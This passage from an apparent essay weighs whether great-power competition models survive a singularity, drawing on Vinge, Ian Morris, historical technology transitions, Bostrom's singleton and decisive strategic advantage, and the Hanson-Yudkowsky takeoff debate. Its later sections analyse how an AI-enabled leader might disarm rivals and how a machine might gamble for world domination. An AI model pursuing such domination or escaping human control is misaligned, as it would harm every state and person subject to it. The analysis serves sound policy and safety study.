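Vinge gives a reason to share that last doubt. He expects superhuman minds to communicate at such high bandwidth that they could copy and merge parts of themselves, and enlarge or shrink their self-awareness to suit a problem. It would then be unclear what counts as two rivals, and a theory about several separate agents might have nothing to apply to. This is a more serious objection to the old models than the claim that nothing beyond the singularity can be predicted. But it is itself a prediction about minds after the singularity, so anyone who relies on it can no longer make that claim.

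### Competition in Vinge's own account

Vinge himself uses a structural model, one that does not depend on who is in power or what they are like. He argues that no ban on AI could hold, because each advance offers rivals too great an advantage to forgo. He also argues that rules strict enough to control a superhuman machine would leave it clearly less able than an unrestricted one, so human competition would favour the more dangerous design.

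The evidence for this is mixed. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the policy researcher Miles Brundage recalls that the Soviet Union blatantly broke the treaty against biological weapons, as Vinge's reasoning would suggest. But he adds that norms against these weapons seem to have slowed their spread to minor states and non-state groups. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is now racing to superintelligence, though one would expect it to if the advantage were as compelling as Vinge thinks. They also warn that American talk of a race could push China into one.

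Vinge can consistently hold that competition explains events up to the singularity and that nothing explains them afterwards, but only if the boundary between the two periods is fairly sharp. In 1993 he imagined a runaway that might transform the world within a month or two, or even a day or two. His *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (2005) also considers a "soft takeoff", in which the transition takes years and people may dispute when it began and ended. Governments would keep arming and bargaining throughout such a transition, and would need some way to judge what their rivals were likely to do.

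Vinge listed Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* under soft takeoff. Kurzweil evidently thinks we can foresee far more of the future than Vinge thinks we can, since he gives a figure for machine intelligence in 2045 and describes how people with enhanced minds will live. By Vinge's reasoning, an unenhanced author cannot know enough to describe such lives.

Kurzweil's record suggests that technological change is partly predictable. He overestimated how fast computing would get cheaper, but he was right that its price would fall enormously. Even with a perfect forecast of that price, we would not know who would own the computers or whether the owners would trust one another.

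### If the singularity does not happen

Vinge's 2007 talk was about futures in which machines never surpass humans. He supposed that programmers never learn to exploit more powerful hardware. In this scenario, large automation projects fail spectacularly, demand for better chips disappears, and manufacturers slow down even though no physical barrier stops them. In 2040, the Singularity still hasn't arrived, and elderly enthusiasts are asking where it is.

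Vinge thought it "very plausible" that these people would return to mutual assured destruction, in which each side deters the other by being able to destroy it even after being attacked. He recalled that between 1970 and 1990 the nuclear powers might have used tens of thousands of warheads within days, perhaps without any conscious political decision to start. He feared that environmental stress could contribute to a new confrontation, and that the result could end civilization. He also described a Golden Age of peace and universal comfort, but found it much less plausible than a "Wheel of Time" in which civilization repeatedly collapses and recovers.

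Given the progress in AI since 2007, software failure looks like a poor explanation for why a singularity might not happen. The nuclear scenario doesn't depend on that explanation, because two states could threaten each other with destruction while using AI far better than today's, as long as it remained well short of the minds Vinge imagined.

Vinge still regarded the singularity as the most likely *non-catastrophic* outcome, which allows that catastrophe could be more likely. He also said that if the singularity does not happen, planning beyond the next fifty years could have great practical importance. Someone who accepts his whole argument and gives the singularity a 60% chance by 2060 still leaves a 40% chance that it will not have happened by then. Planners in that world, which might have large nuclear arsenals, would still need the old models.

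### Fearon's question and the reply

James Fearon, who analysed the commitment problem in 1995, raises a related difficulty in a recent chapter for Perry World House. He asks how anyone can usefully define something that, by hypothesis, we cannot now conceive of. He doubts that it is worth trying, and regards "vastly exceeds human capabilities" as a placeholder.

Fearon complains that debates about superintelligence turn into Calvinball, the comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go. Whatever defence one side proposes, the other can imagine a new ability that lets a superintelligence defeat it. If any ability consistent with physics is allowed, he argues, the only rational policy is to destroy all superintelligence research immediately, by force if necessary. Racing to build a superintelligence first would make little sense, because people could not trust even their own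 government with godlike abilities.

He prefers to ask what a superintelligence could not do. It could not travel faster than light. If a general privately tossed a coin to choose between lines of attack, the superintelligence would lack the information to know the result before the order went out. It also could not say for certain whether the United States and China will be at war in 2028, because the answer depends on too many interactions that nobody can observe.

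If Fearon is right about these limits, rivals advised by superintelligent machines would still be partly uncertain about each other's plans. Much of the conflict that structural models predict comes from that uncertainty. Fearon's example of a war in 2028 also shows that Vinge's conclusion is too strong. Nobody can now predict the date of the next great war, and scholars have not discarded their models for that reason.

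In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues replied that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. People could hardly have conceived of viruses before modern medicine, yet biological warfare turned out to be a real risk. Their point is correct, but Fearon's remark was mainly about method. He says he has no considered view on whether AI agents might themselves become a threat, and he gives separate, technical reasons to think nuclear deterrence would survive.

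Rendall and colleagues compare people speculating whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. No gorilla could have foreseen the rifle, but an observer who knew only that humans were far cleverer and wanted the land could have made a good guess about who would get it.

Vinge's argument therefore supports calling the models obsolete in the sense that they would no longer predict the course of competition, though competition itself may well continue. Even then, some models would be affected more than others. Power transition theory would suffer badly because it depends on measuring when a challenger catches up, and possibly nobody would know which assets to count. The commitment problem would survive because a government can doubt a rival's promise without that measurement.

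## Ian Morris's case that East and West will cease to matter, and what earlier transitions did

Ian Morris, a historian and archaeologist at Stanford University, came upon the singularity while studying why a few countries around the North Atlantic had come to dominate the world, and whether they would continue to. In *Why the West Rules--For Now* (2010), he concludes that they won't, because wealth and power are moving to East Asia. But he thinks that by the time the East catches up, it may no longer matter very much which is ahead. Either something like Kurzweil's singularity will have transformed humanity, or civilization will have collapsed, an outcome he calls "nightfall".

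Morris extends a trend he measured over the past fifteen thousand years, so others can check each step of his reasoning, whereas Vinge's argument starts from what we cannot know.

### An index of social development

Morris thought scholars were talking past one another about the rise of the West because they had never agreed on what they were explaining. He proposed to measure social development, which he defines in *Social Development* (2010) as a group's ability to master its physical and intellectual environment and get things done. The definition covers how people feed themselves, settle disputes, extend their power over other communities, and resist other communities' attempts to do the same. A high score doesn't mean that people are better or happier.

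In *The Measure of Civilization*, Morris (2013) explains that the index has four parts: energy captured per person, including food and fuel; organization, measured by the size of the largest city; war-making capacity; and information technology. Each part is worth up to 250 points, with the full 250 going to the highest level that East or West had reached by 2000. Tokyo set the maximum for organization with 26.7 million people in 2000, so every 106,800 people are worth one point. New York, with 16.7 million, earned the West 156 points. The West had full marks in the other three parts, which brought its total to 906.

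Morris uses "East" and "West" to mean the societies that grew out of the first farming regions in China and southwest Asia, respectively. He scores the most developed part, or core, of each at any given date. The Western core moved from the Middle East to the Mediterranean, then to north-western Europe, and finally to North America. By his scores, the West led from the end of the ice age until about the sixth century CE, and the East then led for some 1,200 years, until the Industrial Revolution.

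The four parts do not count equally in practice. Currie (2014), in *Developing Scales of Development*, points out that energy generally makes up three-quarters or more of the score. The index gives one point for every 920 kilocalories used per person per day, a rate based on the roughly 230,000 an American used in 2000. A forager who used 4,000 therefore earns more than four points, while ancient Rome's million inhabitants earn only nine, even though organizing a city that large was remarkable for the time. Currie also objects that Morris sometimes scored Eastern armies by comparing them with Western ones, so the index partly assumes the difference it is meant to measure. But when Currie looked at city sizes alone, he found much the same pattern of leads and reversals.

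Morris says his graph is certainly wrong, and asks how wrong it would have to be to mislead us. If he has overrated one region by 10% and underrated the other by 10%, the pattern still holds. Errors of 20% would change it, but they would also imply absurdities, such as ancient Rome being more developed than Japan in 1900. This is a reasonable defence of the index as a rough picture of the past, but it doesn't show whether the trend will continue for another century.

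### From 906 points to 5,000

If both regions keep developing as fast as they did in the twentieth century, the East will catch up with the West in 2103. Morris knows this date is falsely precise, and adds that he will be dead before anyone can prove him wrong. He was startled that the two lines met as high as roughly 5,000 points. The West had gained about 900 points between the ice age and 2000, and would now gain about 4,000 more in a single century.

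Morris calls this a conservative linear projection, but it is linear only on a logarithmic scale. If the West gained 900 points in fifteen thousand years, it gained at most 900 in the twentieth century, and another 900 would bring its score to about 1,800 by 2100. To reach 5,000 by 2103, the score has to grow by about 1.7% a year, doubling every 42 years.

Steady percentage growth is a fair assumption for the twentieth century, but a small change in the rate makes a large difference over a hundred years. If the West's score grew at half that rate, it would reach about 2,100 in 2100. That would still be a bigger change than humanity has ever seen in a century, but it would still make sense to ask which country was ahead.

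The date when the lines cross is just as sensitive. If, for illustration, the East starts at 60% of the West's score and grows half a percentage point a year faster, it catches up in about a century. If its advantage is a third of a percentage point, it takes about a century and a half. In an article for Prospect, a British magazine, Morris himself says the East would dominate as early as 2050 if change keeps accelerating.

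Some components of Morris's index are not rising as his projection requires. Morris calculates that the largest city of 2100 would have 140 million people, more than five times as many as Tokyo in 2000. If energy use rose by the same multiple, each American would use about 1.2 million kilocalories a day. According to the US Energy Information Administration, energy use per person in the United States has fallen by about a fifth since 2000. Americans have hardly become less capable, so energy use may be a poor guide to capability from now on. When an audience member suggested in 2013 that city size might also stop measuring organization, Morris agreed that indexes like his might turn out to be "a great joke" in 20 or 30 years.

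His shorter-term forecasts have had mixed results. In *The Evolution of War* (2012), he expected China's economy to overtake America's in the 2020s, and it has, but only if one adjusts for China's lower prices. He also thought that robotic, nanoscale and genetic weapons would probably dominate advanced warfare by 2020. Drones have since become central to the war in Ukraine, but nanoscale and genetic weapons have not.

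Morris accepts that the trend may not continue. He finds that past collapses involved the same five things: mass migration, epidemics, state failure, famine and climate change. All five threaten the present century, and this time a collapse could involve nuclear weapons. He rules out a future in which people get better machines and otherwise live much as they do now. He calls that idea the Star Trek fallacy, because the characters in the original series had warp drive but still had the manners of 1960s Los Angeles.

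### Whether rivals would disappear along with East and West

Morris believes geography largely decides which region leads. Northwest Europe is about 3,000 miles from the Americas by sail and China about 6,000, a difference that became important only when people built ocean-going ships. If technology makes distance meaningless and people merge with machines, geography can no longer favour one region. In *The Next Giant Step for Humans* (2011), an excerpt from his book, he imagines historians looking back from 2103 on a "single posthuman world civilization". They might find our worry about whether the West would keep ruling "a little ridiculous".

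East and West might well cease to matter, but models of great-power competition concern rivalries between states, and those could all continue. Great powers have often fought their worst wars within one of Morris's regions. Britain and Germany were both Western in 1914, and Japan and China were both Eastern in 1937. Currie notes that even the Persian Empire belonged to the Western core when it fought the Greeks.

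Morris's argument about geography also doesn't show that nobody would lead. In his own history, whenever technology changed geography's effects, the lead moved somewhere else. If geography stopped mattering altogether, the leader might be whoever had the best software or the most ruthless government.

War-making capacity also supplied 250 of the West's 906 points. Morris expects a 5,000-point world to have weapons that make nuclear bombs as irrelevant as machine guns made muskets. Other people would care who owned those weapons. To conclude that ownership wouldn't matter, Morris needs a reason to think the owners would have stopped threatening one another, and his theory of war is the best candidate.

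### How conquest might put war out of business

Morris argues that war has made people safer in the long run. Foragers who lost a fight could usually move away. Farmers had cleared fields and dug ditches, and other farmers occupied the land around them, so the losers stayed and the winners absorbed them into larger societies. He told Wiblin and Harris (2022), in *Ian Morris on what big-picture history teaches us*, that "governments scare their people straight". The new rulers did this because they wanted taxes, which peasants could not pay if they were killing one another and burning one another's barns.

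Morris estimates that 10 to 20% of people in Stone Age societies died violently. Ancient empires cut this to between 2 and 5%. The rate rose to perhaps 5 to 10% across much of Eurasia between 200 and 1400 CE, when horsemen from the steppe kept breaking up empires. In the twentieth century it was 1 to 2%, including the world wars and genocides. When speaking, he usually rounds the overall change to a fall from 10% to 1%.

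A leading power can do some of the work of a government in relations between states. After 1815 Britain policed the oceans, and other governments avoided starting a major war unless they were confident that Britain would stay out. But the trade that Britain protected also enriched Germany and the United States. As they caught up, Morris argues, doing nothing began to look riskier than gambling on war, and the result was war in 1914. He saw alarming similarities in the 2010s, with the United States in Britain's place.

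This account is close to those of Organski and Gilpin, who also thought that a leading state's decline was dangerous. Morris therefore relies on older models like theirs to explain how the century might end in nightfall. A nuclear war over the succession to American leadership would make the East-West question irrelevant, but those models would have correctly predicted the war.

Morris's theory of falling violence works best inside a state's borders, where one ruler has beaten all the others. Extending it to the whole world would require one power to conquer the rest. Morris notes that by the 1980s many people thought only a world government could prevent annihilation, yet history suggested that only a war could create one, and that war would leave nobody to govern. Whether states could create one by agreement is a separate question. Morris hopes institutions will evolve a way around the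 need for such a war, but says it is unclear how.

In a 2023 podcast interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Morris applied the theory to machine intelligence. Most people in rich countries avoid violence because they would lose more than they gained. A professor who hit an annoying student with a rock, for example, might win the argument but would lose far more. Morris suspects that superintelligent machines would be so much stronger than humans, and would want so few of the things humans want, that neither side would gain by attacking the other. Machines might want energy, but he expects them to find plenty.

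His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, replied that European settlers had also been much stronger than the people living in North America and had taken their land. Morris asked whether machines would want land, and said several times that he might be overoptimistic. Elsewhere in the interview, he said that if we judge by the record of competition between species, humans as we know them will probably be extinct quite soon.

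Even if he is right about machines and humans, the argument applies only when one party is far stronger than the other. The professor keeps the peace because the state could crush him. Two great powers with equally good machines would each have something to fear from the other, and no higher authority would keep the peace between them.

### What the critics say about the theory of war

Anthropologists disagree about the rate of violent death in prehistory. Morris cites the work of Lawrence Keeley, and of Samuel Bowles and Herbert Gintis, for his figure of 10 to 20%. In *Pinker's List* (2013), R. Brian Ferguson argues that well-known compilations of prehistoric deaths overrepresent unusually violent sites. Douglas Fry and Patrik Söderberg (2013) examined 148 killings in 21 societies of mobile foragers and found that people acting alone had committed more than half, which looks more like murder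 than war. José María Gómez and colleagues (2016), who compared humans with other mammals, put the rate for the earliest humans at about 2%.

The matter is hard to settle from bones, because an arrow that hits only flesh leaves no mark on a skeleton and a cracked skull may come from a fall. If the original rate was about 2%, much of the violence that governments later suppressed may have arisen with farming and the first states. Morris would still have good evidence for the last five centuries in Europe, where written records show that homicide fell steeply as states grew stronger.

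In *No true war is bad?*, the economist John Quiggin, writing as John Q (2019), disputes the claim that war builds ever larger states. He was answering a newspaper article by Morris, whose book he had not read. He accepts that the argument fits the Roman Empire but sees no trend towards bigger states in the nineteen centuries since. Two or three dozen countries now occupy Rome's former territory. Even if the European Union counts as a new empire, its founders created it to avoid war.

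Morris has a partial answer. He says that wars between 200 and 1400 often broke large societies into smaller ones because empires could not stop cavalry raids from the steppe, and that guns later put an end to this. He also observes that there were more independent governments in the 1990s than ever before, yet no state had ever dominated the planet so thoroughly. Territorial size may therefore be the wrong measure. But if he counts wars that enlarge states as "productive" and wars that shrink them as "counterproductive", hardly any war could disprove the theory. The theory needs a way to predict which kind a war will be.

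Quiggin also objects that the record of falling violence partly reflects luck and selection. If a nuclear war had killed billions, nobody would be writing newspaper articles about the decline. Morris estimates that twentieth-century wars killed about 100 million people, and that a nuclear attack on cities in the 1980s would have killed more than a billion. By those figures, even a one-in-ten chance of such an attack during the Cold War would mean as many expected deaths as all the century's actual wars caused.

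The statistics of war are a similar reason for caution. Four years before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Aaron Clauset calculated in *Trends and Fluctuations in the Severity of Interstate Wars* (2018) that the relative peace since 1945 would have to last another 100 to 140 years before anyone could confidently distinguish it from chance.

### Farming created the first states

Morris's account of the past may be more useful than his projection, because it covers earlier changes that were as deep for the people who lived through them as the one he expects, and it shows what happened to their rivalries. The dates below for the spread of farming come from *The Evolution of War*.

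| Region | Cultivation under way | Fully domesticated crops and animals | First states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southwest Asia | by 9500 BCE | about 7500 BCE | about 3500 BCE |
| South Asia | by 7500 BCE | about 5500 BCE | about 2750 BCE |
| East Asia | by 7500 BCE | about 5500 BCE | about 1900 BCE |
| Mexico and Central America | by 6500 BCE | about 3300 BCE | around 1 CE |
| Andes | by 6500 BCE | about 2800 BCE | around 1 CE |

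Southwest Asia had a head start of about two thousand years because it had more wild plants and animals that people could domesticate. Farmers everywhere gained at the expense of foragers, whom they soon outnumbered. Morris guesses that perhaps one society in ten managed to feed a growing population by domesticating plants and animals, and that those societies then took over nearly all the others.

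But the first farmers did not keep their lead over other farmers. They lived in hills where rain watered the crops. People on the dry plains of what is now Iraq mastered irrigation only around 5000 BCE, but their fields then yielded more than the hills ever did, and the first cities grew up there. The hill farmers ended up poorer than the people who had adapted their invention.

After the shift to farming, rivalry grew more organized. Raids and ambushes gave way to walls, sieges and standing armies, and groups that could no longer run away had to win or submit. The number of independent groups fell as some absorbed others, but the survivors were larger and fought bigger wars. The competitors also changed. A forager band had no treasury, border or king, and most of what scholars now write about great powers would have made no sense to its members. Some writers expect a singularity to transform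 states in roughly the way farming transformed bands.

People still wanted to survive among neighbours whom nobody could control when bands gave way to cities. Someone who understood why one band feared another would have had a fair idea why one Sumerian city built walls against another, even if they had never seen a wall.

### Britain's industrial lead

Britain industrialized first, starting in the late eighteenth century. Paul Bairoch's *International Industrialization Levels from 1750 to 1980* (1982) estimates each country's share of world manufacturing.

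| Country | 1800 | 1860 | 1900 | 1913 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 4% | 20% | 18% | 14% |
| United States | 1% | 7% | 24% | 32% |
| Germany | 3% | 5% | 13% | 15% |
| China | 33% | 20% | 6% | 4% |

Morris dates Britain's unchallenged position from Napoleon's defeat in 1815 to the 1860s, a little under fifty years. Citing figures from memory, he says the American economy was about half the size of Britain's in 1842 and twice its size by 1904. Britain remained rich throughout. In the century that followed, he says, western Europeans lost their dominance but came to live more than thirty years longer and to earn about five times as much.

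The lead let Britain defeat China and rule India while it lasted, but it didn't let Britain control the other European powers, which soon had steam engines of their own. Britain needed French help to fight Russia in the Crimea, and could not stop Prussia from beating France and uniting Germany in 1871. The great powers of 1914 included newcomers such as Germany, Japan and the United States, and their armies travelled by rail and fired shells made in factories. Balance-of-power thinking still described their alliances well enough, but generals who expected the war to resemble Napoleon's were badly wrong.

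In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding examines why industrial leads moved from one country to another. He finds that spreading a general-purpose technology, one with uses in almost every trade, mattered more than inventing it or leading in one sector. Many scholars had thought that a state rose by dominating the newest industries, such as cotton textiles or chemicals, and collecting the profits while its monopoly lasted. Spreading a technology takes decades and depends more on having many ordinary engineers and mechanics than on a few brilliant scientists.

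He tests this on three industrial revolutions. Other countries also had good science around 1800, but Britain had more people who could build and repair machines, and they took mechanization into many trades. In the late nineteenth century Germany led in chemistry, yet the United States overtook Britain because American firms used machine tools to make goods ranging from guns to bicycles, and American colleges trained large numbers of mechanical engineers. Later, Japan took the lead in consumer electronics and memory chips, and many people expected it to overtake the United States. It never did, and Ding attributes this largely to the slower spread of computing through the rest of Japan's economy.

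Guns had followed the same course centuries earlier. The oldest known true gun, from 1288, comes from Manchuria, and within forty years manuscripts in Florence and Oxford showed better ones. Europeans then improved guns in constant wars with one another and used them to conquer much of the world.

Ding's finding suggests that the first country to build a superintelligence might not gain the most from it. But this assumes that the supply of skilled people limits how fast a country can adopt new technology. If AI systems could do the work of the mechanics and engineers, they might redesign a country's factories and offices much faster than colleges could train people to do it. Factories and power lines would still take time to build, and a government or a trade union could still reject the changes.

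CSET describes another way the ranking can change, in which a major innovation alters the value of things countries already have. Railways made the ingredients for steel more valuable, which enriched the places that had them. Between the world wars, Germany devised new ways of using motor vehicles and radios together, and its army gained more from them than armies that treated them as improvements to the old way of fighting. CSET compares this to evolution, in which a trait that was a handicap can become an advantage when the environment changes.

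It is hard to know in advance which traits those will be. In 2021, CSET suggested that AI systems that need a lot of data might favour authoritarian states, which already collect so much on their own people. Since then, the leading language models have been trained mostly on text and code, much of it from the open internet, and surveillance records seem to have given no great advantage in building them. The comparison with evolution explains past rises and falls well, but it is much harder to use for forecasting.

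### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States tested the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945. Its monopoly lasted four years and six weeks, until the Soviet Union tested its own bomb on 29 August 1949. In July 1949 American intelligence still thought the most likely date for a Soviet bomb was mid-1953. Spying had helped the Soviets build the bomb sooner, and their first device was a close copy of the one that destroyed Nagasaki.

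The nuclear monopoly gave the United States less power than one might expect. The country had only nine bombs in the middle of 1946 and about fifty in 1948, and each took a crew around two days to assemble. Stalin had a huge army near western Europe, and during those years he tightened his hold on Eastern Europe. When he blockaded West Berlin in 1948, the Americans moved bombers to Britain but did not attack, and supplied the city by air instead.

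Once both sides could destroy each other, the rivalry changed more than it had under the monopoly. The superpowers never fought each other directly on a large scale, but they armed and supported others in wars that Morris estimates killed about ten million people between 1946 and 1989. They also competed over living standards, in what he calls a war of production, and the Soviet Union lost. A great power had fallen without a major war, which earlier scholars would have thought unlikely.

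Nuclear weapons most weakened those models described earlier that expected great powers to settle their ranking by fighting. Fear of a rival and the search for allies remained good predictors of what governments did. Nuclear weapons are the narrowest of Morris's examples, since they transformed war but did little to change how people earned a living. A singularity would presumably change both at once.

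### What three cases can show

Competition between groups survived farming, industry and nuclear weapons. Any one of these cases shows that a deep change in technology does not have to end competition, but all three together do not prove that it will survive every such change. If we start by treating every survival rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, then after three survivals in three transitions, Laplace's rule of succession gives a (3 + 1)/(3 + 2), or 80%, chance that competition will survive the next one.

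That figure assumes that a singularity belongs with the other three, which people who expect one deny. In his 2023 interview, Morris told the story of a turkey that has three hundred good days on the farm and concludes that the next will be good too, but the next day is Thanksgiving. The turkey needed to know why the farmer was feeding it, and more good days would only have made it more confident that they would continue.

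The cases do offer some reasons. In all three, several competitors survived the change, none gained lasting power over the rest, and humans went on making the decisions. Leads also lasted long enough for others to respond. Measured in Hanson's doubling times for the world economy, the two economic leads look more alike than they do in years. Two thousand years was about two doublings under farming, and fifty years is about three under industry. If the economy came to double every few weeks, a lead of two or three doublings would end within a season. But two examples are very weak evidence that leads last a similar number of doublings, and one season might be enough if the leader could use it to disarm everybody else.

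The earlier transitions also had more room for failure. Morris points out that most societies failed to invent farming but others succeeded, and that if Britain had not industrialized, some other country almost certainly would have within a century. He regards today's world as running a single experiment because its economies are so closely tied together, and a failure could be final.

Followers caught up in earlier transitions because they could copy the leader. Britain banned skilled workers from emigrating until 1824 and restricted exports of machinery until 1843, but Samuel Slater memorized how a cotton mill worked, left in 1789 and built one in Rhode Island. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the American bomb project, passed its secrets to the Soviet Union. Each man could deliver much of the knowledge behind the leader's advantage while it was still useful. A stolen design for a superintelligence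 might be several generations out of date by the time a spy delivered it.

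## Whether the first power to arrive would dominate the rest

Britain's industrial lead lasted about fifty years and the American nuclear monopoly about four, and neither allowed its holder to rule the other great powers. Many people who work on AI think a lead in machine intelligence might allow this. If it did, balance-of-power theory would lose its central premise, that weaker states can together stop a stronger one.

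### What it would mean to win

Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose growth model Thorstad criticised, coined both terms that people use for this outcome. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he defines a decisive strategic advantage as technology and other strengths that would let an actor achieve "complete world domination". *Counter considerations on AI arms races* points out that the usual case for racing assumes some AI system could give a present-day superpower such an advantage.

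A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. According to Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005), this agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy and control the main features of its domain, such as taxes and who holds which territory.

An actor could have a decisive advantage and never use it. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, her notes for a reading group on Bostrom's book, reports his view that people holding such an advantage are less likely than a machine to turn it into a singleton, partly because the two would treat risk differently. A participant in the group suggested that the United States would probably have refused an even chance of ruling the world or being destroyed, while a machine that cared only about the size of the prize might have accepted.

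A singleton would end great-power competition by Waltz's standard, because it would end anarchy. One authority could enforce every agreement, and weaker states would have no second power to join. Organski's rising challenger could never catch up, since the singleton would detect its rise and stop it.

A singleton could take forms other than dictatorship. Bostrom's examples include a democratic world republic, a superintelligent machine that enforces a few background rules and otherwise goes unnoticed, and even a moral code so widely shared that it enforces itself. States might also create a singleton by treaty. People in a singleton could still pursue different aims, as they do in a liberal democracy. They could compete for money, office or followers, but not build armies to threaten one another.

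Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. He points to the growth of human organization from bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and international bodies. The trend is real, but Quiggin argued against Morris that states have not kept getting bigger since Rome, and that objection applies here too.

Bostrom also argues that when a state adopts a ruinous economic system, its people can leave, its neighbours can overtake it, and their success can inspire reformers at home. A bad singleton would face no such correction, and with good enough surveillance it might last forever.

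The usual account of how a singleton would arise begins with a race. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) calls this account the dominance doctrine. In it, AI systems take over AI research, so whoever has the best systems also improves them fastest. The leader's systems then design new weapons and help to mass-produce them. Eventually the leader can disarm its rivals without suffering much harm itself, and it shuts down their AI programmes by threat or force. Each step assumes that the leader can control its own AI systems.

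Some proponents compare the winner to the Spanish conquistadors facing the Aztecs. In Grace's reading group, one member noted that a few hundred Spaniards had conquered an empire, and that it had happened twice, under Cortés in Mexico and Pizarro in Peru. Others replied that smallpox was a large part of the reason and that many local rebels had joined the Spanish. The rebels matter most for a theory of the balance of power, because they show that weaker powers may not want to unite against a stronger one even if together they could stop it. The Tlaxcalans could have helped the Aztecs resist the Spanish, but they hated the Aztecs more and sided with Cortés.

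### How a few months could become a large gap

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whom Amadori and colleagues quote, thinks a lead of mere months could be decisive. Whether it could depends on how fast capability is growing. Suppose capability doubles every T months, and the follower reaches each level L months after the leader. The leader is then always L/T doublings ahead, so its capability is

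2^(L/T)

times the follower's.

| Capability doubles every | Follower 1 month behind | 4 months behind | 7 months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| year | 1.06 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| month | 2 | 16 | 128 |
| fortnight | 4.5 | about 400 | about 38,000 |

The two-week doubling time comes from Bostrom, who writes near the start of *Superintelligence* that the world economy would double that fast after another of Hanson's jumps.

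A large ratio doesn't guarantee domination. In the mid-1980s the United States had roughly ninety times as many nuclear warheads as China, but China remained independent. Whether a ratio of 16 or 400 would let the leader dominate depends on what the leader has more of and how much of it the follower needs to be safe.

The table also assumes that the lag stays the same while everything else speeds up. Only L/T matters, so if the follower copies ten times faster when progress becomes ten times faster, the ratio doesn't change. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* illustrates uniform acceleration by compressing the century after 1925 into ten years. On that timescale, the first atomic test comes about 200 days after the discovery of fission, and the American nuclear monopoly lasts only the five months in which the Soviets do four years' work.

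MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that everything would speed up equally, because people and institutions can't. If events had moved ten times faster, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted about 31 hours, with Kennedy still thinking at the ordinary human pace. A country behind the leader might keep up if its machines did the copying, but it would fall many doublings behind if it waited for a parliament to vote on the budget.

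Under hyperbolic growth, the ratio rises even if the lag is fixed. Take two closed economies that both follow

dY/dt = 0.03Y²

which is the hyperbolic equation from earlier with b equal to 1. One starts at size 1, so it grows at 3% a year. The other starts at 0.8 and grows at 2.4%. The solution is

Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − 0.03Y₀t)

| Year | Leader | Follower | Ratio | Leader's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
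| 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 1.25 | 56% |
| 20 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 62% |
| 30 | 10 | 2.9 | 3.5 | 78% |
| 33 | 100 | 3.8 | 26 | 96% |

The follower grows throughout, and by year 33 it is nearly five times its original size and growing at more than 11% a year. It takes eight years and four months to grow from 0.8 to 1, and it reaches every later size exactly that long after the leader did. The ratio between their sizes rises so sharply because the leader grows more and more during that lag.

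Ord's argument about generation times would cap the ratio. If output can never double in less than a year, for example, both economies eventually double once a year and the ratio settles at 2^8.3, or about 320. If both later reach the same physical limits, the follower catches up eight years after the leader stops growing, so a leader who wanted permanent rule would have to use the advantage before then.

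Everything in this calculation also depends on the two economies being closed. They don't trade, the follower copies nothing, and neither sabotages the other. (Whether rivals would try sabotage, and what it might start, is a large question of its own.)

### The debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated most of this on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008, in an exchange that became known as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. "Foom" is the imagined sound of a machine improving itself very suddenly. They debated the subject again in person in June 2011, at the offices of the trading firm Jane Street Capital.

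Hanson expected AI to arrive the way farming and industry had. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* summarizes him as expecting many people to invent and improve many technologies over decades, building on one another's work. He found it plausible that machines would eventually do nearly every mental task better than people, but he could not see why one machine, built by one project, should pull ahead of everyone else combined.

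To show what was odd about the idea, Hanson invented a company called UberTool, whose tools make its staff better at making tools. It plans to keep every improvement to itself until it can take over the world economy. Hanson asked whether anyone should invest in it. In the 1960s, Douglas Engelbart's laboratory in California tried something somewhat similar, building computer tools, including the mouse, to make its own researchers more productive. The ideas spread around the world, and the laboratory did not come to dominate the economy.

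Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools helped his researchers type and find documents but did not change their brains, so they did the hard thinking no faster than before. He argued that an AI that redesigned itself would also get better at redesigning itself.

They also disagreed about sharing between AI projects. Hanson thought modern producers succeed by buying most of what they use from others, so a project that traded ideas and parts with its rivals would beat one that tried to do everything alone. Yudkowsky pointed out that human ancestors had no way to share the benefits of larger brains with chimpanzees. It might be equally hard for AI systems of very different designs to use one another's improvements.

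Later events suggest that Yudkowsky was closer to the truth about how much one insight can matter, and Hanson about who gets to use it. Grace quotes Hanson as saying that in nine years as an AI researcher he never saw a choice of architecture, the overall design of a system, make a huge difference compared with other reasonable choices. The transformer, a neural network design from 2017, did make a huge difference, and nearly all the leading language models use some form of it. But the Google researchers who invented it published it, and within a few years Google's competitors in America and China had built their own models on it.

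This doesn't settle the debate, because Yudkowsky was talking about machines that do research themselves, and people still direct the research. In later work he left open whether an explosion would happen inside one project or across the whole economy, as the outline in *New report* shows.

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who shares much of Hanson's view, estimated in a contribution to Grace's notes that a team with a budget of a billion dollars would have to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world. Its output would then be worth about ten trillion dollars, still a modest fraction of the world's total. He thought such a jump in productivity conceivable but unlikely.

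A member of the reading group objected that a project doesn't need to outproduce the world if it can defeat the world's armies, or steal faster than others can produce. Christiano answered that a company without an army is more likely to lose its property to a government than to rob one. His figure is also out of date, since a company that controlled a trillion dollars' worth of resources would need to become only about a hundred times more productive to outproduce the world.

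Even if no single jump is needed, Hanson's side can answer that growth would be continuous, rivals would trade for technology or steal it, and coalitions would form against the frontrunner. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster, set out this answer in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) in order to argue against it. He used historical analogies to argue that gradual growth could still produce a decisive lead. He later added a note saying he had found a big mistake in his argument, and he never published the improved version he had planned.

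### Whether one country could outgrow the rest

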